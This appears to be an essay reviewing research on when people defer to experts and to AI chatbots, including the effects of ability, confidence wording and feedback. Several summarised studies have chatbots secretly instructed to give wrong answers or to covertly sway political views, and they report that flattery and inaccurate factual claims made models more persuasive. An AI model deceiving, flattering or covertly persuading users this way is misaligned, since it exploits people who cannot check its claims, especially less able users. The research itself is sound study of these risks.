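The two listeners may feel equally convinced, but the expert should triple her estimate while the novice should hardly change his. It would take more than twenty independent convincing arguments to move the novice as far as one moves the expert. The difference comes from the ratio between how often true claims convince each listener and how often false ones do, which is 80 to 20 for the expert and 80 to 75 for the novice. An adviser who has learned which arguments work on novices can convince them of false claims even more often. A persuader who could convince experts of false claims as easily as true ones would put them in the novice's position.

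The novice can do better by finding out what the expert thinks. If he learns that she is convinced, he too should move to 31%. But he has to know that she is an expert. If he thinks there is an even chance that she is only another novice, he should move to about 16%. Most of the benefit of deferring to experts therefore depends on being able to recognise them.

A listener who can't judge an argument should give it little weight and give more weight to who is making it. If less able people can judge fewer arguments, a negative b3 would partly reflect good sense. Relying on the speaker would become a problem when they go by signs of intelligence that have little to do with knowledge.

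But Alexander's policy protects whatever the listener already believes, so someone who starts out wrong about vaccines can use it to ignore a good doctor. Alexander avoids this by taking his starting beliefs from established experts, but people who distrust those experts will start from different beliefs. A claim that is probably false can also be worth a quick check. If an adviser convinces Daniel that his pension provider has overcharged him, a phone call may be worthwhile even if there is only an 11% chance that the adviser is right.

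### Choosing between two experts

Daniel's problem is harder if he consults two advisers and they disagree. In his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem. He asked how a novice could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert, and identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

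The novice can start with the arguments. Even if Daniel can't judge them directly, he can notice whether one adviser answers objections while the other only repeats herself. Goldman accepted this as indirect evidence but warned that a quick, smooth reply may just reflect practice in debating, and the Dr Fox experiments support his caution. Arguments are more useful when an expert can break them into steps a novice can check. Daniel didn't see how to work out his balance, but he might well follow someone who took him through it one year at a time.

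He can also ask what other experts think. Goldman's main point is that agreement among experts adds evidence only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's testimony. With the figures from the pension example, one convinced expert moves Daniel from 10% to 31%, and a second who has judged the argument independently moves him to 64%. If the second is repeating the first, Daniel should stay at 31%.

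Credentials record the judgments of other experts, such as examiners and professional bodies. They are the easiest evidence to obtain, but Daniel has to know which bodies have high standards. Credentials also cover a whole field, so they are little evidence of what someone knows about a particular question, and two advisers who disagree may both be fully qualified.

Interests and biases are easier for a novice to assess. Daniel needs no financial knowledge to discount the advice of someone who earns a commission. But the commission doesn't prove that the advice is wrong, and it won't help him choose between two advisers who both earn one. A whole profession can also share a bias, and comparing its members would not reveal it.

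Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. As with Dunning's free throws, checking the result takes less skill than producing it. Luck makes track records harder to judge in finance. If 1,000 fund managers each had a 50% chance of beating the market in any given year, about 31 of them would beat it five years in a row without any skill. Daniel would need a long series of predictions, including the failures, which advisers rarely advertise. Keeping track of who was right also takes mental effort, as the witness experiment described by Birch and colleagues showed.

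### Gurus and gullibility

"The Guru Effect", a 2010 paper by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, describes how some experts gain authority because nobody can understand them. Readers who trust a famous thinker expect his work to be worth the effort. When they can't understand a passage, they conclude that it must be deep, and if they find a meaning in it, they credit him with that too. They take as further evidence the admiration of other readers, who may not have understood the passage either. His reputation can therefore grow without anyone checking his ideas, much as in Goldman's example of the guru and his followers.

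Mock jurors in Cooper and colleagues' study behaved somewhat like this when they found a distinguished scientist's testimony more persuasive in jargon than in plain language. The effect seems to need an existing reputation, since Oppenheimer's readers marked students down for using long words. It probably isn't confined to less intelligent people, because most readers of obscure philosophers are well educated, and people with no interest in such books are unlikely to be misled by them.

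Sperber's frequent collaborator Hugo Mercier doubts that people are gullible in general. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that human communication could not have evolved if listeners routinely believed things that harmed them, since they would have done better to stop listening. People therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, evaluate the reasons and keep track of who deserves trust. He points out that political campaigns and propaganda change far fewer minds than people assume, and usually work best on those who already agree. Egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice too little weight, fits this view.

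Mercier and Sperber argue that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own. This doesn't require individuals to be good reasoners. *Skepticism and human reason* (2023), a Crooked Timber post about an article Mercier co-wrote defending ordinary people's ability to figure things out, explicitly rejects that assumption. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9% of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, but 75% of small groups did. Many students who could not find the answer evidently accepted it when someone explained it. Dunning's participants saw the perfect scorer's answers without her reasons, which may be why they failed to recognise how good she was.

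The puzzle, though, has an answer that can be proved correct in a few steps. Much of what people need experts for can't be proved so easily, and Mercier's evidence is weaker where listeners can't check the reasons. His evolutionary argument also concerns the conditions in which human communication developed, when people mostly dealt with speakers they knew and would meet again. It is less reassuring about strangers with rehearsed arguments.

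Mercier also argues that open-mindedness depends on the more sophisticated ways of evaluating information, so people who can't use them should become more stubborn rather than more gullible. The Estonian experiments fit this prediction, since people with lower fluid intelligence changed their attitudes less after a correction. The eyewitness studies don't fit it, since people of lower ability were more likely to accept false details. Witnesses may absorb a false detail without noticing that there is anything to evaluate.

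## Do people defer to AI systems because they seem intelligent?

People who think ChatGPT is more intelligent tend to take more of its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. They also rated, from 1 to 100, ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten related to feelings, such as fear, happiness and guilt.

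On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for feelings, and they switched in 58% of disagreements. The results imply that someone who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched roughly 3 or 4 percentage points more often. People who credited it with more feelings switched somewhat less often, though the evidence is weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

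This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed. Someone who knows little geography has good reason to take ChatGPT's advice, and may also be more likely to think a chatbot is knowledgeable. Average intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the quiz, so taking the advice probably did not raise the ratings.

The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from ten people who had taken the quiz earlier. Each participant saw one person's answers, which let the researchers control the advice. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves (63%). Participants who happened to get better advice didn't rate ChatGPT as more intelligent or switch more often. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had little chance to notice how good the advice was. Their impression of ChatGPT's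 intelligence must have come mostly from elsewhere, perhaps from its reputation or from using it before.

Following the advice did no harm on average, and participants got 63% of answers correct both before and after receiving it. When two equally accurate people disagree about a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so switching makes no difference on average. Participants could have improved their accuracy if they had switched only when they were unsure.

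### Learning that an adviser is wrong

People stop following an AI system that keeps making mistakes, provided someone points out the mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. They also said how sure they were of each answer. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

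They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. By then, the groups differed only in their adviser's record and in whether they had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

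The table shows how many participants the adviser persuaded on the fifth question.

| Participants' view on the fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

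The first two experiments had 123 and 128 American undergraduates, including some whose adviser was right half the time. The third had 420 participants, about half of whom had conversations, so each of its figures in the table comes from around 50 people. Without feedback, people showed no sign of trusting a bad adviser less. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it does not show that they preferred one.

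The third experiment is more worrying because participants had answered the fifth question correctly and were about 95% sure of their answer, so every adviser had to talk them out of a right answer. In the first experiment, participants were so unsure that the researchers would have expected about 40% of them to switch by chance.

Participants without feedback did not believe everything the adviser said. When they disagreed with it in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting a false claim didn't make them more suspicious of the adviser on the next question. Similarly, Daniel might reject a chatbot's figure for his savings because he has his statement in front of him, and then believe what it tells him about his pension.

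Distrust did not always change what people did, either. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed the unhelpful adviser, but just afterwards participants rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. They were also unsure whether the adviser had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

The other half of the participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message in which "The LLM Assistant" named the supposedly correct answer. The message persuaded 17% of them, while the conversations persuaded 42%. If people had simply deferred to the AI as a source, the message should have worked nearly as well as a conversation, so most of the adviser's influence depended on its ability to argue. But people may have been persuaded without following the arguments. In the Missouri experiment on the comprehensive exam, strong arguments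 made a speaker seem better qualified, and a fluent explanation of physics may have the same effect on someone who can't check it.

### AI advisers against human ones

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37, and kept 386 after exclusions. Some played the adviser, and the analysis covers the 263 who received advice. These participants learned the correct answers as they went along, and they ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

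Both figures include questions on which the participant and the adviser agreed from the start. On the fifth question, where they always disagreed, the results for the separate groups average about 71% for AI advisers and 48% for human ones. The AI also had an advantage on the first question, before either type of adviser had a track record. Participants began with high trust in the AI and mainly lowered it when it made mistakes.

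The AI label can't explain this advantage, because the researchers called every adviser, human or AI, "an advisor". Of the participants with an AI adviser, 94% still identified it as one, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought it was an AI. Among those with a human adviser, 51% of the people who thought it was an AI were persuaded, compared with 47% of those who thought it was human, a difference that could be due to chance.

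The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and they had to argue against their own answer about half the time. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Even when their assigned answer was right, people made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. So the AI seemed more knowledgeable partly because it knew more than these advisers, and physics teachers would have been a tougher comparison.

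Jones and colleagues also searched 3,563 conversations from all four experiments for tactics that predicted successful persuasion. Neither mathematics nor appeals to authority predicted it. Flattery was the clearest predictor, with odds of persuasion about 1.8 times as high when it was used, after the researchers accounted for other tactics. An adviser might flatter people who are already starting to agree, but flattery in its opening message also predicted success. Only an experiment that varied flattery at random could show that it causes persuasion. Still, displays of learning don't seem to fully explain the AI's success, and liking may matter too. People high in need for cognition were somewhat harder to persuade.

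Participants in these experiments earned no money for correct answers, which may have made them more willing to follow the adviser. The models were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and people may respond differently to the newer models that have since replaced them.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who can't judge an answer can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined how often people do this when an AI system is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online and an AI model that almost always got them wrong.

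In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the remaining experiments, they ranged from 17% to 41% without AI and from 1% to 8% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, with much the same result.

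Participants with AI also became more confident as they became less accurate. In the third experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The fall in accuracy shows that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, because some participants must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

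People may have copied the AI's suggestions simply because they had nothing to lose by guessing. To test this, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering makes money on average only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, participants with AI still declined to answer only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for those without it. Based on the average results, a participant without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and one with AI about 38 cents.

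Payment made people more careful. They asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right. In the fourth experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, they also said "I don't know" more often, both with and without AI. Evidently, they could trust their own judgement more when they had a reason to.

The AI was unreliable, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know it was unreliable. Chatbots answer many questions about films correctly, and some newer models the researchers tried got most of these questions right fairly often. Following the AI was overreliance, but not necessarily foolish given what participants knew. The researchers also did not test whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. If it does, that might be an improvement.

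The results look very different from egocentric discounting, in which people give advice too little weight. One possible reason is that participants in most advice experiments commit to an answer before they see the adviser's. Here they could look at the AI's answer first, as people often do with chatbots, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

### Long explanations and confident wording

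Chatbots rarely say "I don't know", and they can produce a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. Participants therefore treated length as a sign of expertise, even though it didn't indicate accuracy.

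Oppenheimer's readers were less impressed by authors who used needlessly long words. But a chatbot can explain at length in plain language, and Oppenheimer's results suggest that being easy to read would make it seem more intelligent. The extra length can also help when the details are relevant. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people better judge when to rely on an AI system, by showing where its reasoning differed from theirs.

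An AI system's confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback on the answers reduced but did not eliminate it. This goes further than the confidence heuristic, in which a listener uses the speaker's confidence to judge the speaker. A user whom the AI has made more confident may stop looking for advice at all.

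Unlike the students in Pulford and colleagues' study, who stood to lose money by bluffing, a chatbot has no earnings at stake. Its confident wording is useful only if its developers have matched that confidence to how often the system is right, and a user can't check this from a single answer.

Advice can make people slightly more confident in themselves even when it doesn't include a confidence rating. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and gave about half of them ChatGPT's suggestions for two of the events. Those people became more confident in the AI's planning and slightly more confident in their own. The evidence for the rise in self-confidence is weak (p = 0.042), and the rise didn't last when they planned the next event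 without help. Li and colleagues did find a lasting effect, perhaps because their AI's advice included a confidence rating.

In their plans, people who received suggestions covered 56% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each set of suggestions. People who received the suggestions included only 18% of those missing steps, compared with 25% for those who worked alone. The suggestions looked complete, which probably discouraged people from wondering what was missing.

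### Deference or good reasons?

A person who changes their mind after talking to an AI system may have deferred to it or found its reasons convincing. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two using everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

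In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy. People ended up about 13 points closer to the selfish option after reading advice for it than after reading advice for the unselfish one. The supposed philosopher and ChatGPT were equally persuasive, though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

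In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated this version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the good version. But when both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, they were equally persuasive.

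This is hard to explain if people follow an AI system because of a general belief that it is intelligent. It seems to conflict with the results for ChatGPT and country populations, but participants in that quiz saw only the name of a country, so they had nothing to judge except the source. AdviceAI gave several sentences of advice, and people could at least see whether the advice made sense. The results also resemble those of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, in which most participants followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row.

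The third study tested whether the reasons themselves were persuasive. All 663 participants read advice to choose the selfish option. One group saw the same reasons as before. Another saw only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, added to keep the advice equally long. A third saw absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

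The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer if they see nothing obviously wrong with it. They also cite a study by Krügel and colleagues, which used a different sort of dilemma, about whether to sacrifice someone, and found that adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation made it no more persuasive.

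Another possible explanation is that the "good reasons" added little that people hadn't thought of, because the main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, which is already part of the dilemma. The neutral restatement reminded people of the higher price too. No group read the dilemma twice without any advice, so some people might have moved towards the selfish option just from thinking about it again. A better test would use a strong reason that most people would not think of themselves.

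Jones and colleagues, however, found that conversations were far more persuasive than bare answers on factual questions. Their participants were nearly certain of a right answer and probably needed a reason to give it up. People with a mild preference about somebody else's laptop needed much less persuading. So the evidence for deference is strongest where people have weak opinions and the advice looks reasonable.

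### When nobody asked for advice

Most of these experiments measured how people respond once they are looking at an AI system's answer, and many used questions on which participants had little knowledge or no strong opinion. AI systems are not always more persuasive than people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness, though the results varied considerably between studies.

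Persuasion is also much weaker when users haven't asked about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' existing positions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

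Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have changed it by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw an argument about basic income, because they rarely discussed anything related to it. But this explains only part of the difference. Among people who did see the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks were brief, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had trusted the chatbot more at the start changed their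 views somewhat more, but this could be due to chance.

Participants in the hidden-persuasion group also noticed the change to some extent. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might have more influence but would risk driving users away. However, Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, and they did not train it to be more persuasive, which a determined company might do.

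Hidden bias can still change people's opinions when they discuss a subject directly with a chatbot. In a separate test before the eight-week campaign, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to present social media more favourably. Those participants' opinions became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the campaign, and more than half of that difference remained three weeks later. Daniel would be in a similar position if he asked a chatbot where to put his savings and its owner earned a commission on one of the funds.

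## Do less able users defer more to AI?

Most experiments on AI advice record how often people follow it but do not test their intelligence. Shaw and Nave (2026) did both in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. According to their abstract, people with lower fluid intelligence showed greater "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

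### A chatbot with secret instructions

Participants worked through seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, each with a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each answer. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in AI, answered five questions about need for cognition and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence.

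The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed a right answer 92.7% of the time and a wrong one 79.8%. They were also more confident on average than those without the chatbot (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

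These averages understate how much wrong advice lowered accuracy on the puzzles where people used the chatbot. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of them. If wrong advice had no effect on the other puzzles, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the ones where people consulted it.

People with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow a wrong answer. A score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of following it (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) by 0.23. If someone of average fluid intelligence followed wrong answers 80% of the time, someone one standard deviation above average would follow them about 48% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below, about 95%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data would fit anything from 32% to 64% for the higher scorer,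 but even a drop from 80% to 64% is large.

### The later experiments

In the second experiment, 485 people did the same task, about half of them with a 30-second limit on each puzzle. The table shows how much a score one standard deviation higher on each trait multiplied the odds of consulting the chatbot and of adopting its answer. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Trait | Consulting it (experiment 1) | Adopting its answer (experiment 1) | Adopting its answer (experiment 2) |
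|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70* | 0.23 | 1.09* |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74* | 0.84* |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 2.51 |

In the second experiment, fluid intelligence had no detectable effect on how often people consulted the chatbot or adopted its answers, but trust in AI predicted both.

The two experiments are not quite comparable, because the first's figures for fluid intelligence and trust cover only wrong answers, whereas the second's apparently combine right and wrong ones. Combining them could hide a real difference, since able users might adopt more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones and still have the same overall rate as less able users. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend looking at reliance on both right and wrong answers for this reason. Still, if less able people simply deferred more, they should have adopted more answers of both kinds,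 and the second experiment gives no sign of that.

Participants in the second experiment also barely distinguished good advice from bad. Without a time limit, they adopted 80.3% of right answers and 74.6% of wrong ones. If hardly anyone caught the errors, higher ability could not have helped participants much.

The third experiment tested payment and feedback, and Shaw and Nave report no separate result from it for fluid intelligence in the main paper. In the combined data from all three experiments, the odds of solving a puzzle were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. That ratio would fall to about 11 for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence (a factor of 0.69) and rise to about 45 for people one standard deviation higher in trust (a factor of 2.81).

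They also separately analyzed cases in which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. People adopted that answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1%. The odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than solving the puzzle were 0.37 times as high for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. This comparison partly reflects the ability to solve the puzzle, because it does not count people as resisting the chatbot if they rejected its answer but then made their own mistake.

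The abstract is therefore accurate about the combined data, in which less able people lost more when the chatbot was wrong. But the result varied between experiments. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, describes the patterns in the individual differences as consistent, which is true of trust but not of fluid intelligence.

These results also don't answer the title question, because Shaw and Nave did not vary how intelligent the chatbot seemed. They measured the effect of ability on influence (b1), not the interaction (b3). Their first experiment is relevant to apparent intelligence in that less able participants can't have trusted AI much more than others did, since the correlations among all the traits were small (between −0.19 and 0.18).

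### Spotting errors and deferring less

A person who follows wrong advice less often may defer less in general, or may just be better at noticing when advice is wrong. These explanations are hard to tell apart, as an invented example shows.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both follow a chatbot's advice unless they spot a mistake. Ruth spots 60% of its mistakes, so she follows 40% of its wrong advice. Daniel spots 20%, so he follows 80%. Neither is more deferential, because they have the same policy, but Ruth's odds of following wrong advice are 0.17 times Daniel's. That is a bigger difference than the odds ratio of 0.23 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, so better detection alone could produce a result like theirs.

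If the advice is right a proportion r of the time and a user spots a proportion d of the errors, then:

accuracy = r + d(1 − r)

| Advice right | Ruth (spots 60% of errors) | Daniel (spots 20% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 92% | 84% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 25% | 70% | 40% |

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was right about half the time. At that accuracy, Daniel would be 20 points behind Ruth in this example. If the advice were right 95% of the time, he would be only 2 points behind, but he would still make twice as many mistakes as she does, and a mistake about something like his pension could be serious.

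Now suppose that Daniel would score 40% on his own and Ruth 80%. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, following it gains Daniel 56 points and Ruth 18, so the less able user gains far more by deferring. Daniel would break even with a chatbot that was right 25% of the time, and Ruth with one that was right 50% of the time.

The example leaves out false alarms. If Daniel also rejected one right answer in ten, he would lose another 9.5 points with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, more than twice what he loses by missing errors. Telling him to be more suspicious could make him worse off, unless he mainly doubted the wrong answers. The 95% also has to apply to the questions he asks. A chatbot might average 95% by getting thousands of easy questions right and do much worse on pensions.

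### When the wrong answer is tempting

Another problem is that the chatbot's wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles were the ones that come to mind anyway. A person who thinks the ball costs ten cents and then gets the same answer from the chatbot counts as having followed wrong advice, even though she has not changed her mind. A switch rate leaves out such cases, but Shaw and Nave could not calculate one because their participants gave only one answer, after any consultation.

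Less able people presumably fall for these puzzles more often, so they would appear to follow more wrong advice even if the chatbot influenced nobody. Someone who would give the tempting answer 60% of the time on his own will match the chatbot's wrong answer 60% of the time even if he ignores it, compared with 20% for someone who would give it 20% of the time. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the chatbot did influence people, but the 79.8% figure overstates how much, and some of the apparent effect of fluid intelligence probably comes from people giving wrong answers they would have given anyway.

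Users also have trouble catching a tempting error because it matches their first thought. The match feels like confirmation, so nothing prompts them to check. Ordinary chatbot errors, such as a wrong date, may match users' guesses less often.

A cleaner study would measure participants' intelligence and ask them questions that none of them could check, such as those about obscure film details in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. If less able people still followed more of the advice, the reason could not be that more able people are better at spotting bad advice.

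Detection also depends on whether people look for errors at all. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites, as a sign of overreliance, an experiment on product research in which people using an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where the tool's accuracy was low. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) seemed to work at an earlier stage than ability. People high in it consulted the chatbot less often, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its answers. Need for cognition was associated with more resistance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people could not choose whether to consult the adviser.

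### How catching an error changes trust

A user who catches an adviser's mistake may also defer to it less afterwards, because the mistake is a reason to trust it less. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. The researchers paid people for right answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either another person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

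People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. People got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. They agreed with Claude's wrong answers 45.7% of the time and with human persuaders' wrong answers 35.4% of the time.

In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. With another model, DeepSeek v3, it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. Among people who had resisted a human persuader in the same way, agreement barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

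People who catch errors tend to know more, and might have agreed less on the later questions anyway. But that should have been equally true of those who had a human persuader, so it probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The result conflicts with the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people who resisted an AI adviser's false claims became more suspicious of it only if they also learned the right answers. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", which may have made them readier to trust it less after catching an error.

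If the result holds, a small difference in how well people detect errors could grow. Ruth would catch a few errors early on, become warier and check more. Daniel would catch fewer, so he would have little reason to change. After a month, Daniel might defer more than Ruth, even though they started with the same policy. Liu and colleagues did not measure intelligence, so this is a conjecture.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of the chats may also help explain why Claude was persuasive. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and its messages required a higher reading level. Its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Sounding certain may therefore have helped, but the researchers did not vary the wording, so the effect may come from other features of Claude's writing that accompany such words.

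### Education, knowledge and political persuasion

Experiments on political opinions avoid part of the detection problem, because a question such as whether to raise taxes has no single right answer. If less able people defer more to AI, they should do so in these experiments too. The experiments rarely include intelligence tests, but some measure education, knowledge or experience with AI.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For some proposals, participants first talked with a chatbot for three minutes. Chatbots instructed to argue for one side shifted people's positions by over 10 percentage points more than chatbots without such instructions, which had no detectable effect.

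The researchers named in advance six factors that might change how far people's views shifted. Five were trust in chatbots, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, and the range of news people followed. None of these made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The sixth was whether the chatbot argued against the person's own party. People's views shifted less when it did, but the researchers had expected no difference and treat the result as needing replication.

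This is some evidence against the idea that only uninformed people are open to persuasion by AI. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the researchers did not measure intelligence, and they used education only to adjust their estimates, not to test whether it changed the effect. The chatbots without instructions had no persuasive effect on average, so only the other conversations could show much about who was easier to persuade. Even in those conversations, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

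A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), might have settled the matter, but the main paper does not report whether less educated or less politically knowledgeable people were persuaded more. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. They asked participants about their education, political knowledge and trust in AI, among other things, and used the answers to help models tailor their arguments.

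Tailoring arguments to each person added only 0.43 percentage points to the models' persuasive effect. Information about whether someone was a graduate therefore did little to make a model more persuasive. Graduates and non-graduates might still differ in how easily they are persuaded, whatever the argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues' main finding was that models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, which suggests a reason why ability might protect people less than one would expect. The persuasive effect was 8.3 points when models were simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 points when they were told to use facts and evidence. With instructions to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Conversations lasted nine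 minutes on average, so even a very able person could not check 25 claims, though she might notice that a few looked doubtful.

### Trust and self-confidence

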